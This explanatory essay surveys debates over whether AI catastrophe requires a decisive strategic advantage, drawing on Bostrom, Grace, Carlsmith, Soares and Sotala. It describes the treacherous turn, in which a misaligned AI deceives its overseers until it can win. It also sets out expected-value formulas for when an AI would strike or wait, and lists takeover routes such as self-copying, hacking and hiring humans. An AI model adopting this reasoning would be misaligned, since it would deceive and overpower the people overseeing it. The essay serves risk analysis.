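# Does the Argument for AI Catastrophe Need a Decisive Capability Advantage?

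## What a decisive advantage is and what the argument uses it for

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as part of an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe for humanity. In the argument, an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its designers did not intend, and it grows strong enough to pursue those goals whatever people do to stop it. These are separate assumptions, and some researchers who take misalignment seriously doubt that any one system would ever get so far ahead of everyone else. Several authors have therefore rebuilt the argument on weaker assumptions about power: many AI systems gaining influence together, influence that builds up over years, AI systems with human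 allies, or a humanity already weakened by earlier disasters.

### The argument in three claims

A clear outline of the classical argument comes from one of its critics. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed it from conversations among people who work on AI risk and then listed the gaps she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) By "superhuman" she means only that a system is somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her three claims are, in substance:

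1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it tends to act so as to bring some outcome about.
2. The outcomes that such systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be capable of taking control of it from humans.

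Grace supports the first claim by citing the commercial value of goal-directed systems and the chance that training produces them by accident. The second claim rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system usually has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its final goal. Even a harmless-sounding goal can therefore bring it into conflict with people. Bostrom's stock example, which Kasirzadeh (2024) retells in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies are raw material.

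The argument needs the third claim to get from defective AI systems to a catastrophe for everyone. The first two claims could both be true in a world with many defective systems, such as paperclip-makers, that their owners can unplug. Grace illustrates this by rewriting the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from human welfare, and they seek power, yet few people think they will end civilisation. If AI systems are different, much of the difference must lie in whether humans can still control them.

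Grace describes two routes, either of which would support the third claim. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, either through extraordinary skill at strategy and at designing technology or after an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI systems keep improving AI systems. Or it might gradually come to control the future, because its greater intelligence brings it more power and resources than humans get on average. A decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense fits the rapid route best. On the gradual route, no system needs to be able to beat humanity at any point before the end. Grace raises objections to both routes, including that intelligence may not outweigh other assets such as money, allies and legal standing.

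Older versions of the argument state the assumption about strength openly. In 2002, Bostrom warned that if people mistakenly gave the first superintelligent entity the wrong goals, it might wipe out humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so" (quoted in Kasirzadeh). *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, defines the AI as capable of disempowering humanity, then argues that it will do so because its misaligned goals give it a reason to. That reasoning leaves open how an AI would become that capable. The assumption is also common in wider discussion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, counts the chains of reasoning that speakers used. Twelve speakers, in fourteen chains, argued that a vastly more capable misaligned AI would displace humanity. Four speakers, in six chains, argued from the gap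 in intelligence alone that humans could not control such a system.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the AI. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, the risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016) used this definition in a five-step path to catastrophe. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The AI improves itself repeatedly. This produces one or more superintelligences, AIs significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. They then use it to cause a major global catastrophe.

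Having a decisive advantage is different from using it, because the advantage is only a capacity. A holder with safe goals would do no harm with it, and the model allows for deterrence, in which someone persuades an AI with unsafe goals that an attack is against its own interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also starts from the premise that misalignment and a vast disparity in strength do not by themselves guarantee disaster. It then considers four cases in which humanity's position grows weaker. In the first, humans can credibly punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. A decisive advantage is therefore at most one ingredient of catastrophe, and those who drop it from the argument doubt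 that it is even necessary.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) applies the same idea to the future, when people may have much better means of detecting and resisting harmful AI, some of them built with AI. For example, the same hacking skill would achieve less against better-defended computers.

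The other feature is that dominating the world may be much harder than causing great destruction, because domination may require a position that no present or future attack can dislodge. Kaj Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that someone with merely human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. Starting that war would not by itself let them rule anyone.

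In Bostrom's account, whether one AI project could get so far ahead of all others depends on the speed of takeoff, the transition from a lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace's notes for a reading group on his book, summarises his reasoning. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. With a six-month lead, if takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If takeoff lasts twenty years, six months is a small lead, and ideas have time to spread. Fast takeoff therefore favours a unipolar outcome, in which one actor dominates the world, and slow takeoff favours a multipolar one, in which many actors hold comparable power. Bostrom expected that an AI with a decisive advantage would probably use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making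 agency able to solve every major global coordination problem.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to the same notes, thought the jump required for this conceivable but unlikely, because new technologies usually spread and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace added that all the copies of an AI program might together be worth more than all human effort and still confer no strategic advantage, because different people control the copies and use them for different ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the speed of takeoff from its concentration, since capabilities can rise very fast without any actor getting far ahead of the others.

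### Catastrophe, disempowerment, extinction

The word "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes, and the weaker versions of the argument do not all support the same one. Sotala uses "catastrophic risk" for anything that might seriously harm human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. A catastrophe of this size would be among the worst events in history, but humanity could recover from it.

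Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose the power to shape their own future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow erosion of human influence, describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People can be disempowered without being killed. Carlsmith compares their position to that of chimpanzees, which still exist although humans largely control their fate. Philosophers do not agree on a single notion of disempowerment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions that one way to resist the argument is to distinguish several notions and question whether the worst of them will come about.

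An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is the obvious case, but Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others that are about as bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small remnant of humanity permanently at subsistence level, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. She also shows that if AI replaced humans as the dominant species, the result need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI was itself intelligent and sentient or went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives.

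An argument that ends in disempowerment needs one more step to reach existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes that step a separate premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* connects the two through an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, assume for their model, without endorsing the view, that it is not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own destiny.

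Permanence is hard to observe, too. Greaves notes that someone assessing a global takeover just after it happened could not be certain that it would last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a related case, a stable totalitarian regime that a revolution could overthrow but very probably will not. Under such a regime, humanity literally keeps its potential but loses most of the value it could have expected. In discussions of AI and power, "permanent" therefore has to allow for a small chance of recovery, or no one could ever apply the word.

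### Who holds the advantage, when, and over whom

In one sense nobody can drop the premise of a decisive advantage. If AI systems permanently disempower humanity, they must be the stronger party by the time they have done so, because otherwise people could take power back. This is true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect disempowerment. It is also much weaker than Bostrom's premise, because the stronger party may be thousands of AI systems with no common plan, none of which could dominate the world by itself. And it does not extend to extinction, since an AI that set off a nuclear war might kill everyone without being able to rule anyone, or even to keep itself running afterwards.

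An exchange among readers of Grace's 2014 notes shows how much this leaves open. One reader cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as cases of decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men with better technology had defeated empires of millions. Others answered that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spaniards, and that disease and the seizure of leaders had contributed much to the victories. The Spaniards clearly had the advantage by the end. Whether Hernán Cortés had it when he landed depends on whether we count his allies' strength as his own, and on whether we compare him with the Aztec empire before or after the epidemics.

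Writers on AI disagree about the same three things: who holds the advantage, when they hold it, and over whom. In the classical picture, the holder is a single system or project, which could then carry out its plans without anyone's agreement. Carlsmith instead describes many misaligned systems, perhaps competing with one another, whose separate gains together disempower humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the exchange about Cortés, suggested a mixed alliance, in which an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events behind the scenes, and somehow in charge when the war ends.

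Timing matters because it determines whether humans would get a chance to respond. People who think the argument needs this premise expect an AI without a decisive advantage either to wait for one or to fail. Sotala objects that an AI may be unable to wait if a rival could strike first, so it may act despite poor odds. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, no strike is needed. AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and human influence shrinks as people become less useful. The advantage exists only at the end of this process, and no one has to have planned it.

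The question of whom the AI needs an advantage over is the least discussed of the three. Bostrom's definition requires an advantage over the whole world, and it is easy to picture that world at full strength. Sotala sets a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough strength to put human society at risk of catastrophe. He argues that the turmoil after one such catastrophe could let a later AI project go wrong on a larger scale. Kasirzadeh describes a slower version, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse with no recovery. She contrasts this "accumulative" risk with "decisive" risk, an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe caused by extremely powerful AI. She uses "decisive" to describe the event, not the AI's lead over everyone else, as Bostrom does.

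## The case that catastrophe requires a decisive advantage

Some people who expect AI to end in catastrophe and some who doubt it agree that the argument depends on an AI system gaining a decisive advantage, but they disagree about whether any system will. Bostrom thinks that one might, and that a capable misaligned system would hide its aims until it could win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI safety researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think so too. Sceptics doubt that any system will get far enough ahead. Without that lead, they argue, humans would correct a misaligned system, or the system would do better by cooperating with them.

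### Why a misaligned system would wait

Suppose a misaligned system can plan and understands its own situation. If it defies people while it is weak, they will switch it off or retrain it before it achieves anything, but if it behaves well, they will give it more work and more access. It therefore does best to cooperate until it is strong enough to win, and then turn on them. Bostrom called this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". Sotala sums up the usual reasoning by asking why an AI that can reach a decisive advantage would act any earlier.

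If this is right, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals would behave the same way. People would also get no chance to learn from failed attacks, because they could not defeat the first open one.

Soares describes what such an attack might look like in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He writes that much of his strategic thinking revolves around decisive strategic advantage, and that an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market worries him far less than one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines, which spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle to building them is good enough thinking, since a system with an internet connection could already obtain money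 anonymously and hire people to do the laboratory work. He also thinks destruction is easier than protection. People who want to end the danger must stop every other AI from destroying the world and then leave the future in good hands, while a system that does not care about humans has a much wider range of cruder options.

In reply to these comments, Carlsmith said he found such stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability. He thought it less plausible that an AI could win through persuasion, economic productivity or the seizure of conventional weapons. Soares answered that the technologies Carlsmith listed, along with ways of hacking human minds directly and physical effects we don't know about, were easily enough for his argument.

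Waiting also requires more of the AI itself. Carlsmith lists what an AI needs before it would rationally seek power in two later essays, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). It must choose its actions by comparing plans, including some that involve taking power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. A power-seeking AI must also be consistent enough to carry out its chosen plan. A long wait makes these last two requirements harder to meet, because the AI has to care about a more distant future and stick to its plan for longer, perhaps through rounds of retraining. Carlsmith expects people to build systems that plan over several years, for example to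 help a company grow, but sees no strong commercial case for unlimited horizons.

### Why a system without the advantage might fail

Grace's first objection to the third claim concerns the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes this to the discoveries and cooperation of many other people, so we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

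AI systems could draw on society's knowledge too, and Grace guesses that they will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. But the power they get from this depends partly on what people allow them to do. Companies would sell the systems' work, and the owners would probably keep the proceeds. People would also hesitate to rely on systems whose values they could not check. Humans would have AI tools of their own, too. Grace writes that an AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 with access to image generators. In some fields, even great intelligence may add little. The best tic-tac-toe player in the world cannot win more often than other competent players, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

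These objections mainly count against a sudden takeover by systems slightly more capable than humans. Grace herself says that the total amount of AI labour matters. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could.

Defenders of the classical argument reply that people will not stop at slightly superhuman systems. People will want AI to do things that humans cannot do at all, such as preventing every disease, and competition will keep making other tasks harder. A political party whose opponent campaigns with a powerful AI needs a better one to win. If people keep building more capable systems, one of those systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity. On this view, Grace's comparison with corporations fails because a corporation consists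 of a limited number of people who coordinate imperfectly, and its capabilities cannot grow the way AI capabilities can.

This reply treats the rest of the world as fixed. But an advantage is decisive only relative to the opposition, so the capability needed for a takeover rises as people gain experience in controlling AI. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword and shield, yet no single soldier can seize even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. Sceptics can then ask why AI systems would eventually take over, when they might find it worthwhile to work for humans in a market economy where humans own most of the property.

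Whether the rising threshold protects anyone depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. If they grow faster than people can learn to control them, other AI systems have to make up the difference. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, after a very fast takeoff, the first superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage. He does not think this is obvious, because slightly weaker systems would already have improved computer security and might be helping to monitor the new one, and rival projects would also be advancing.

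Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single dominant system depends on other AI systems, which might also seek power. If they joined forces with the strongest system, or if each separately stopped working for humans, humans could lose control without any single system having a decisive advantage. He describes humanity as in a "global vulnerability condition" when its continued power depends on AI systems not seeking power, on people's success in limiting what the systems can do, or on some combination. He expects this condition to be much harder to avoid than a decisive advantage for one system.

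### The decision to strike

Grace also doubts that an AI system would want to take over, even if it had some chance of succeeding. She uses her own wish for romance as an example. Controlling the universe would, all else equal, help her find it, but she thinks taking over would be so hard and take so many resources that the idea is laughable as a step towards almost any human goal. A takeover is presumably easier for an AI, and Grace asks whether it is enough easier to go from laughable to obviously the best move.

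A simple calculation makes the question precise. Let W be the value that a system places on winning, L the value it places on trying and losing, and C the value it places on continued cooperation. If it wins with probability p, a strike has an expected value of pW + (1 − p)L. This is greater than C when

p > (C − L) / (W − L)

The formula assumes that the system prefers winning to both alternatives. The numbers in the table are purely illustrative.

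| Situation of the system | W | L | C | Chance of success above which a strike pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation has good prospects | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| It expects its developers to replace it soon | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Good prospects, and failure would be much worse | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Expects replacement, and failure would be much worse | 100 | −100 | 10 | 55% |
| It already has nearly all it wants | 100 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9% |

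Under the formula, the chance of success a system needs before it would strike depends on what it stands to lose as well as on its strength. In the second row, a system would rather strike with an 11% chance of success than keep cooperating, while in the last row a 99% chance is not enough. So a system does not always have reason to hold back until victory is certain.

Carlsmith uses similar quantities and adds one he calls inhibition, which is how much the system dislikes what it would have to do to gain power, such as lying or killing. Inhibition lowers the value of winning. For the system in the first row, an inhibition of 20 points lowers W to 80 and raises the threshold from 60% to 75%. At 40 points, winning is worth no more than cooperating, so a strike would be the worse choice if it had any chance of failing.

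He illustrates the choice with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it. Success would require her to lie and steal, then abandon her normal life and live abroad under another identity. If she fails, the police may catch her. Under the formula, the theft is worthwhile only if she values her present life less than the average of the values she places on success and failure. People who are happy in their jobs, dislike stealing or fear prison would probably not steal at those odds.

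The classical argument avoids these comparisons by assuming that takeover is very easy and that many routes lead to it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains why these assumptions matter. A system that is almost certain to succeed can ignore how bad failure would be, and one with many routes can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It then only needs to prefer the world after a takeover, even slightly, to its best alternative. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI. Even a 1% risk that people would shut it down and destroy its paperclip would make the plan much less attractive, as in the table's last row.

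The incentive argument therefore needs somewhat more than Bostrom's definition provides. A system might have advantages sufficient for world domination and still face a real risk of failure, or its inhibitions might rule out its only route to success. Carlsmith acknowledges that his condition is a little stronger than Bostrom's.

The value of winning also depends on the kind of victory available. Someone might want to rule a flourishing kingdom but not one devastated by nuclear war, even if war were the only way to take it. An AI that needs allies with different goals must expect to share power with them afterwards. An AI with several goals may have to neglect some of them during a long campaign. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a paperclip and spend the week with family, but would have to leave home for a month to conquer the world. Defenders of the classical argument can assume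 an AI strong enough to avoid all these trade-offs, but each such assumption makes the argument depend on a more powerful AI.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has criticised the usual case for expecting an AI takeover, replied to Carlsmith's essay that an AI with alien goals may gain a great deal from lawful cooperation. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips". Seizing the world by force would be risky and take a lot of resources, and other AI systems with something to lose would resist. Barnett adds that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits relative to compromise may also shrink, in which case p and C in the formula would rise together. He points out that most people have different values from his but have not violently overpowered him. That comparison is weaker for an AI that could overpower everyone else, since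 no single person can do that.

Another commenter on the essay thought an AI would place almost no value on cooperation (C), because its goals would hardly overlap with ours and people could not credibly promise it a share of the future. If failure would be no worse than cooperation, the threshold is also close to zero. Much of the disagreement with Barnett is therefore about C, which people can influence. Carlsmith notes that developers can try to make a system's peaceful option more attractive and may have moral reasons to do so.

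Two sceptical arguments are in tension. Grace expects AI systems to gain little power, partly because they may not have wages, property or legal rights, while Barnett expects them to cooperate because they could have all three. A system without them is less likely to win a conflict but has less to lose by trying, so the restrictions that keep it weak can also make a strike worthwhile at lower odds of success.

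Barnett's argument also covers only violent or unlawful takeovers. He concedes that it would not apply if people lawfully and peacefully handed control to AI systems over time.

### Whether a system can afford to wait

The formula compares striking now with cooperating permanently, but a system can also wait. If the system that expects its developers to replace it (C = 10) has a 20% chance of winning today, it does better to strike now than to cooperate permanently. But if its chance will be 90% next year, it may do better to wait, as the classical argument predicts.

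Whether the AI should wait depends on how likely it is to lose its chance to strike in the meantime. Suppose it will still be able to strike next year with probability s, and otherwise gets nothing. With W = 100 and L = 0, waiting is worth 90s and striking now is worth 20, so the AI should wait unless s is below about 22%. These numbers are also only illustrative, but they suggest that an AI whose position is improving quickly would gamble on poor odds only if it faced a very serious threat.

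Sotala argues that rival AI systems can pose such a threat. If two systems could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation, each risks the other moving first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, which may be while that chance is still slim. An AI might also act early with a smaller aim than world domination, such as gaining enough independence to defeat a more powerful rival's takeover attempt.

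In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations develop misaligned systems of modest ability. Many of these prototypes reason that another may be more capable and that their own chances will only get worse. They turn on humanity despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The incentive to wait disappears here because the chance of success does not grow with time. A prototype with a 20% chance of winning both today and next year gains nothing by waiting, and is worse off if there is any risk that it will be replaced. This can happen even without a rival laboratory, if the prototype's own developers plan a better model.

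Sotala offers the scenario as an illustration and gives no probability for it. It depends on systems believing that rivals are close and being unable to make a reliable deal with them. But it shows that the case for waiting depends on a system's prospects as well as its intelligence, and that a rational system might attack and fail. Such an attack could kill hundreds of millions of people without permanently disempowering the survivors. Whether people would respond well enough to prevent another is a separate question.

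### The narrow band

Soares doubts that many systems would ever be in a position to attack and fail. Carlsmith's report had allowed for misaligned systems that cause enormous but limited damage before humans permanently lose control. Soares thinks the "do a trillion dollars worth of damage, but don't Kill All Humans" range of capability, between systems too weak to cause such harm and systems too strong for anyone to stop, is narrower and harder to hit than Carlsmith supposed.

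Soares bases this on the idea that the results of thinking can change abruptly as its quality improves. An AI that gets 90% of the way through working out how to build its microscopic machines does not get machines that are 90% as effective. Soares says he could do a great deal with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If a million hours from fourteen-year-olds were enough for some dangerous task, a system improving quickly might go from useless to dangerous in a weekend. He adds that a system that has escaped control could become more dangerous surprisingly fast, for instance by improving itself.

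Carlsmith accepted part of this, but found the comparison of working hours more convincing than the claim about unfinished designs. He pointed out that powered flight began in 1903 with trips of a few hundred feet and took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. Partly completed work on nanotechnology might likewise give an AI some impressive abilities without letting it kill everyone. Soares agreed that it might, but said such abilities would not be enough for people trying to save the world. Neither gave a measurement of how wide the band is.

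Sotala's idea of "crucial capabilities" suggests that the gap between being able to cause a catastrophe and having a decisive advantage could be fairly wide. He argues that one or two skills, such as biological warfare or hacking, could make an AI dangerous even if it didn't exceed humans in everything else. A system that was very good at designing pathogens might be able to kill millions while remaining poor at defending its own hardware.

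How long systems stay in the band depends on its width and on how fast they improve, so even a narrow band could take years to cross if progress were slow. Soares does not find this very reassuring. He thinks people will already be in the final stage by the time AI contributes significantly to its own development, and that whether this stage lasts three months or three years matters less than how well they have prepared for it.

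If Soares is right, dropping the premise of a decisive advantage changes little in practice. Most misaligned systems that could do grave harm would already have the advantage or would soon gain it, so the classical argument would cover them. The weaker premises matter most if there is a wide band of capability between being able to do grave harm and having a decisive advantage, because many systems could then accumulate power or do serious damage while people could still respond.

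Carlsmith said he sympathised with the claim and had been thinking of revising his estimates, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may often be worlds in which it disempowers humans completely. He still thought some failures could change people's behaviour. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regained control by switching off the internet and destroying many computers. Soares agreed that this might be shocking enough to slow AI development, but he did not expect such a disaster, because an AI capable of that much damage could probably disempower humans completely.

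## Carlsmith's premise: misaligned power-seeking that adds up to human disempowerment

Soares was commenting on a report that Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith stated the argument for AI catastrophe as six premises so that readers could accept or reject each one separately. In the argument, misaligned systems together gain so much power that nearly all humans permanently lose theirs. The argument has no premise that an AI system will gain a decisive advantage.

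### The six premises and their probabilities

The premises describe what will happen by 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers should live to see whether they come true. The claims are about "APS" systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but it doesn't have to be better than them at everything. It makes plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people.

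Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
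| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's doubts about the second premise came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do most tasks without forming an agent that plans. On the third, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of failing because people may respond to earlier, smaller failures,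 the systems may have limited abilities or short-term goals, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale.

Carlsmith warned readers not to take the total of about 5% too seriously. Using optimistic or pessimistic figures for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the premises, such as one that begins when people build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

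A long chain of premises can also make the final estimate too low. People who struggle to imagine that the early premises have come true may underestimate the later ones, and if they are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, each added premise lowers the total further. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, though he admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

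The fifth premise lowers the total risk more than the fourth or the sixth does. If it were certain, the other premises' probabilities would multiply to about 13%. Carlsmith gives humans a 60% chance of keeping or regaining power even after AI systems have done enormous damage, which brings the total down to about 5%.

### Many systems without a single winner

In Carlsmith's words, some of the power-seeking in the fourth premise "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". "In aggregate" means that the power of all the misaligned systems counts together, so the premise would be true if one system took everything or if thousands each took a little. "Permanently" excludes a takeover that people manage to reverse, however much harm it does in the meantime.

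Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI capabilities will rise rapidly, or faster than past trends suggest, or that the rise will leave one actor far ahead of the rest. Nor does he assume an intelligence explosion or a single system that repeatedly improves itself. He writes that some people he has met suppose that existential risk from misaligned AI depends on some combination of these conditions. He thinks they can make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without them.

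Carlsmith also drops the idea of a single dominant system. In a multipolar world, many misaligned systems might compete, bargain and form alliances, but he writes that "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out". Similarly, no single person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have no say in how humans settle disputes.

Carlsmith writes that the human position would seem "tenuous" to him, whatever the takeoff had been like, if nearly all the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and were driving and controlling most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition specifies how powerful any one system must be. Suppose that 200 misaligned systems each controlled 0.4% of the world's production. None of them could conquer a large country alone, but together they would control 80% of production.

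If Grace is right that owners will keep the proceeds of AI labour, AI systems could produce most of the world's growth without controlling it, with people still deciding how to use it. The condition about misalignment is also demanding, but Carlsmith suggests how it could be met. If nobody finds a method of alignment that works on highly capable systems at a competitive cost, many developers could have the same problem at the same time. Even if both conditions hold, humanity's position would be tenuous but not necessarily lost, so the two conditions do not by themselves establish the fifth premise.

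Other arguments explicitly include the capability to win. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) claims that humanity will lose its power by 2100 if AI can cause this and tries to. That claim is close to true by definition, so the dispute is about whether AI will have the capability. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that AI systems seek power and do great damage, and his fifth is about whether they succeed.

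Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reproduces the shorter version's premises. In that 2025 wording, the problem "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", which omits the words "in aggregate" and "permanently". The summary at the start of the 2021 report already used this shorter sentence, so it probably abbreviates the original claim rather than changing it.

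### Seeking power and keeping it

Without a decisive advantage, the argument needs another reason to expect misaligned systems to end up in control. Carlsmith describes a contest in which the systems try to gain power and people try to stop them. A system might improve its own abilities, hide its activities, hack into computers, or obtain money and computing power. It might also take over automated factories, pay or persuade people to help it, influence politics, develop new weapons, or work with copies of itself. Much of this requires no violence, and Carlsmith thinks a system could gain power mainly by selling valuable goods and services.

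These methods also have limits. Advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars. Scientific work may need laboratories, staff and long experiments, which are hard to hide. If training a system took vast resources, improving it might take even more. Carlsmith also concedes, as Grace later argued, that a system can beat the best individuals without beating the best human organisations. He calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", particularly on a large scale. Some systems may seek power in unintended ways but not directly harm people, because they have inhibitions that survive training.

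Correcting misaligned behaviour means detecting it, stopping it and preventing its return. This can be easy, as when a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but it is much harder if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that people will contain a series of increasingly serious failures, in which AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people.

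Such failures could also change how people build and use AI. Companies might recall products, legislators might pass new laws, and governments might agree on bans that would normally seem out of the question. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, probably to their detriment. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

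He gives several reasons why this may not be enough. If capabilities rise quickly, people have little time to learn from one failure before the next. They may also fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, a system that developers punish for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Safer methods may cost money or reduce performance, which puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, including those trying to use aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI. Some people will press ahead regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, yet greenhouse gas emissions remain a problem.

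Misaligned systems may also wait for years after deployment before they seek power openly, as in the classical argument. Carlsmith adds that another system's attack could end the wait by disrupting society, which would make a takeover more likely to succeed and might reduce the benefits of continued cooperation. One failure could therefore lead to others even if the systems had never communicated.

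A simple calculation shows why it matters whether people learn from failures. Suppose there are 20 serious incidents, and people have a 95% chance of correcting the problem each time. If the incidents are independent, the chance that people correct all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each correction instead halves the risk of failure in the next incident, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, the chance of correcting them all is about 90%, however many incidents follow. Real incidents would not be independent, and one uncorrected system need not disempower anybody. But the example shows that a good record of containing failures is not enough if the underlying risk stays the same.

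Carlsmith says a lasting solution will probably require addressing at least one of the problem's causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use risky systems, and the large number of people in a position to take the risk.

### Sharing power with misaligned systems

Misaligned power-seeking could end somewhere between correction and disempowerment. People might be unable to remove a misaligned system, or unwilling to accept the damage that removing it would cause. It might have so many backup copies that they would have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer, or it might control weapons that would make continued conflict extremely destructive. People might then reach a compromise with the system, or confine it to a limited area, and keep part of their power.

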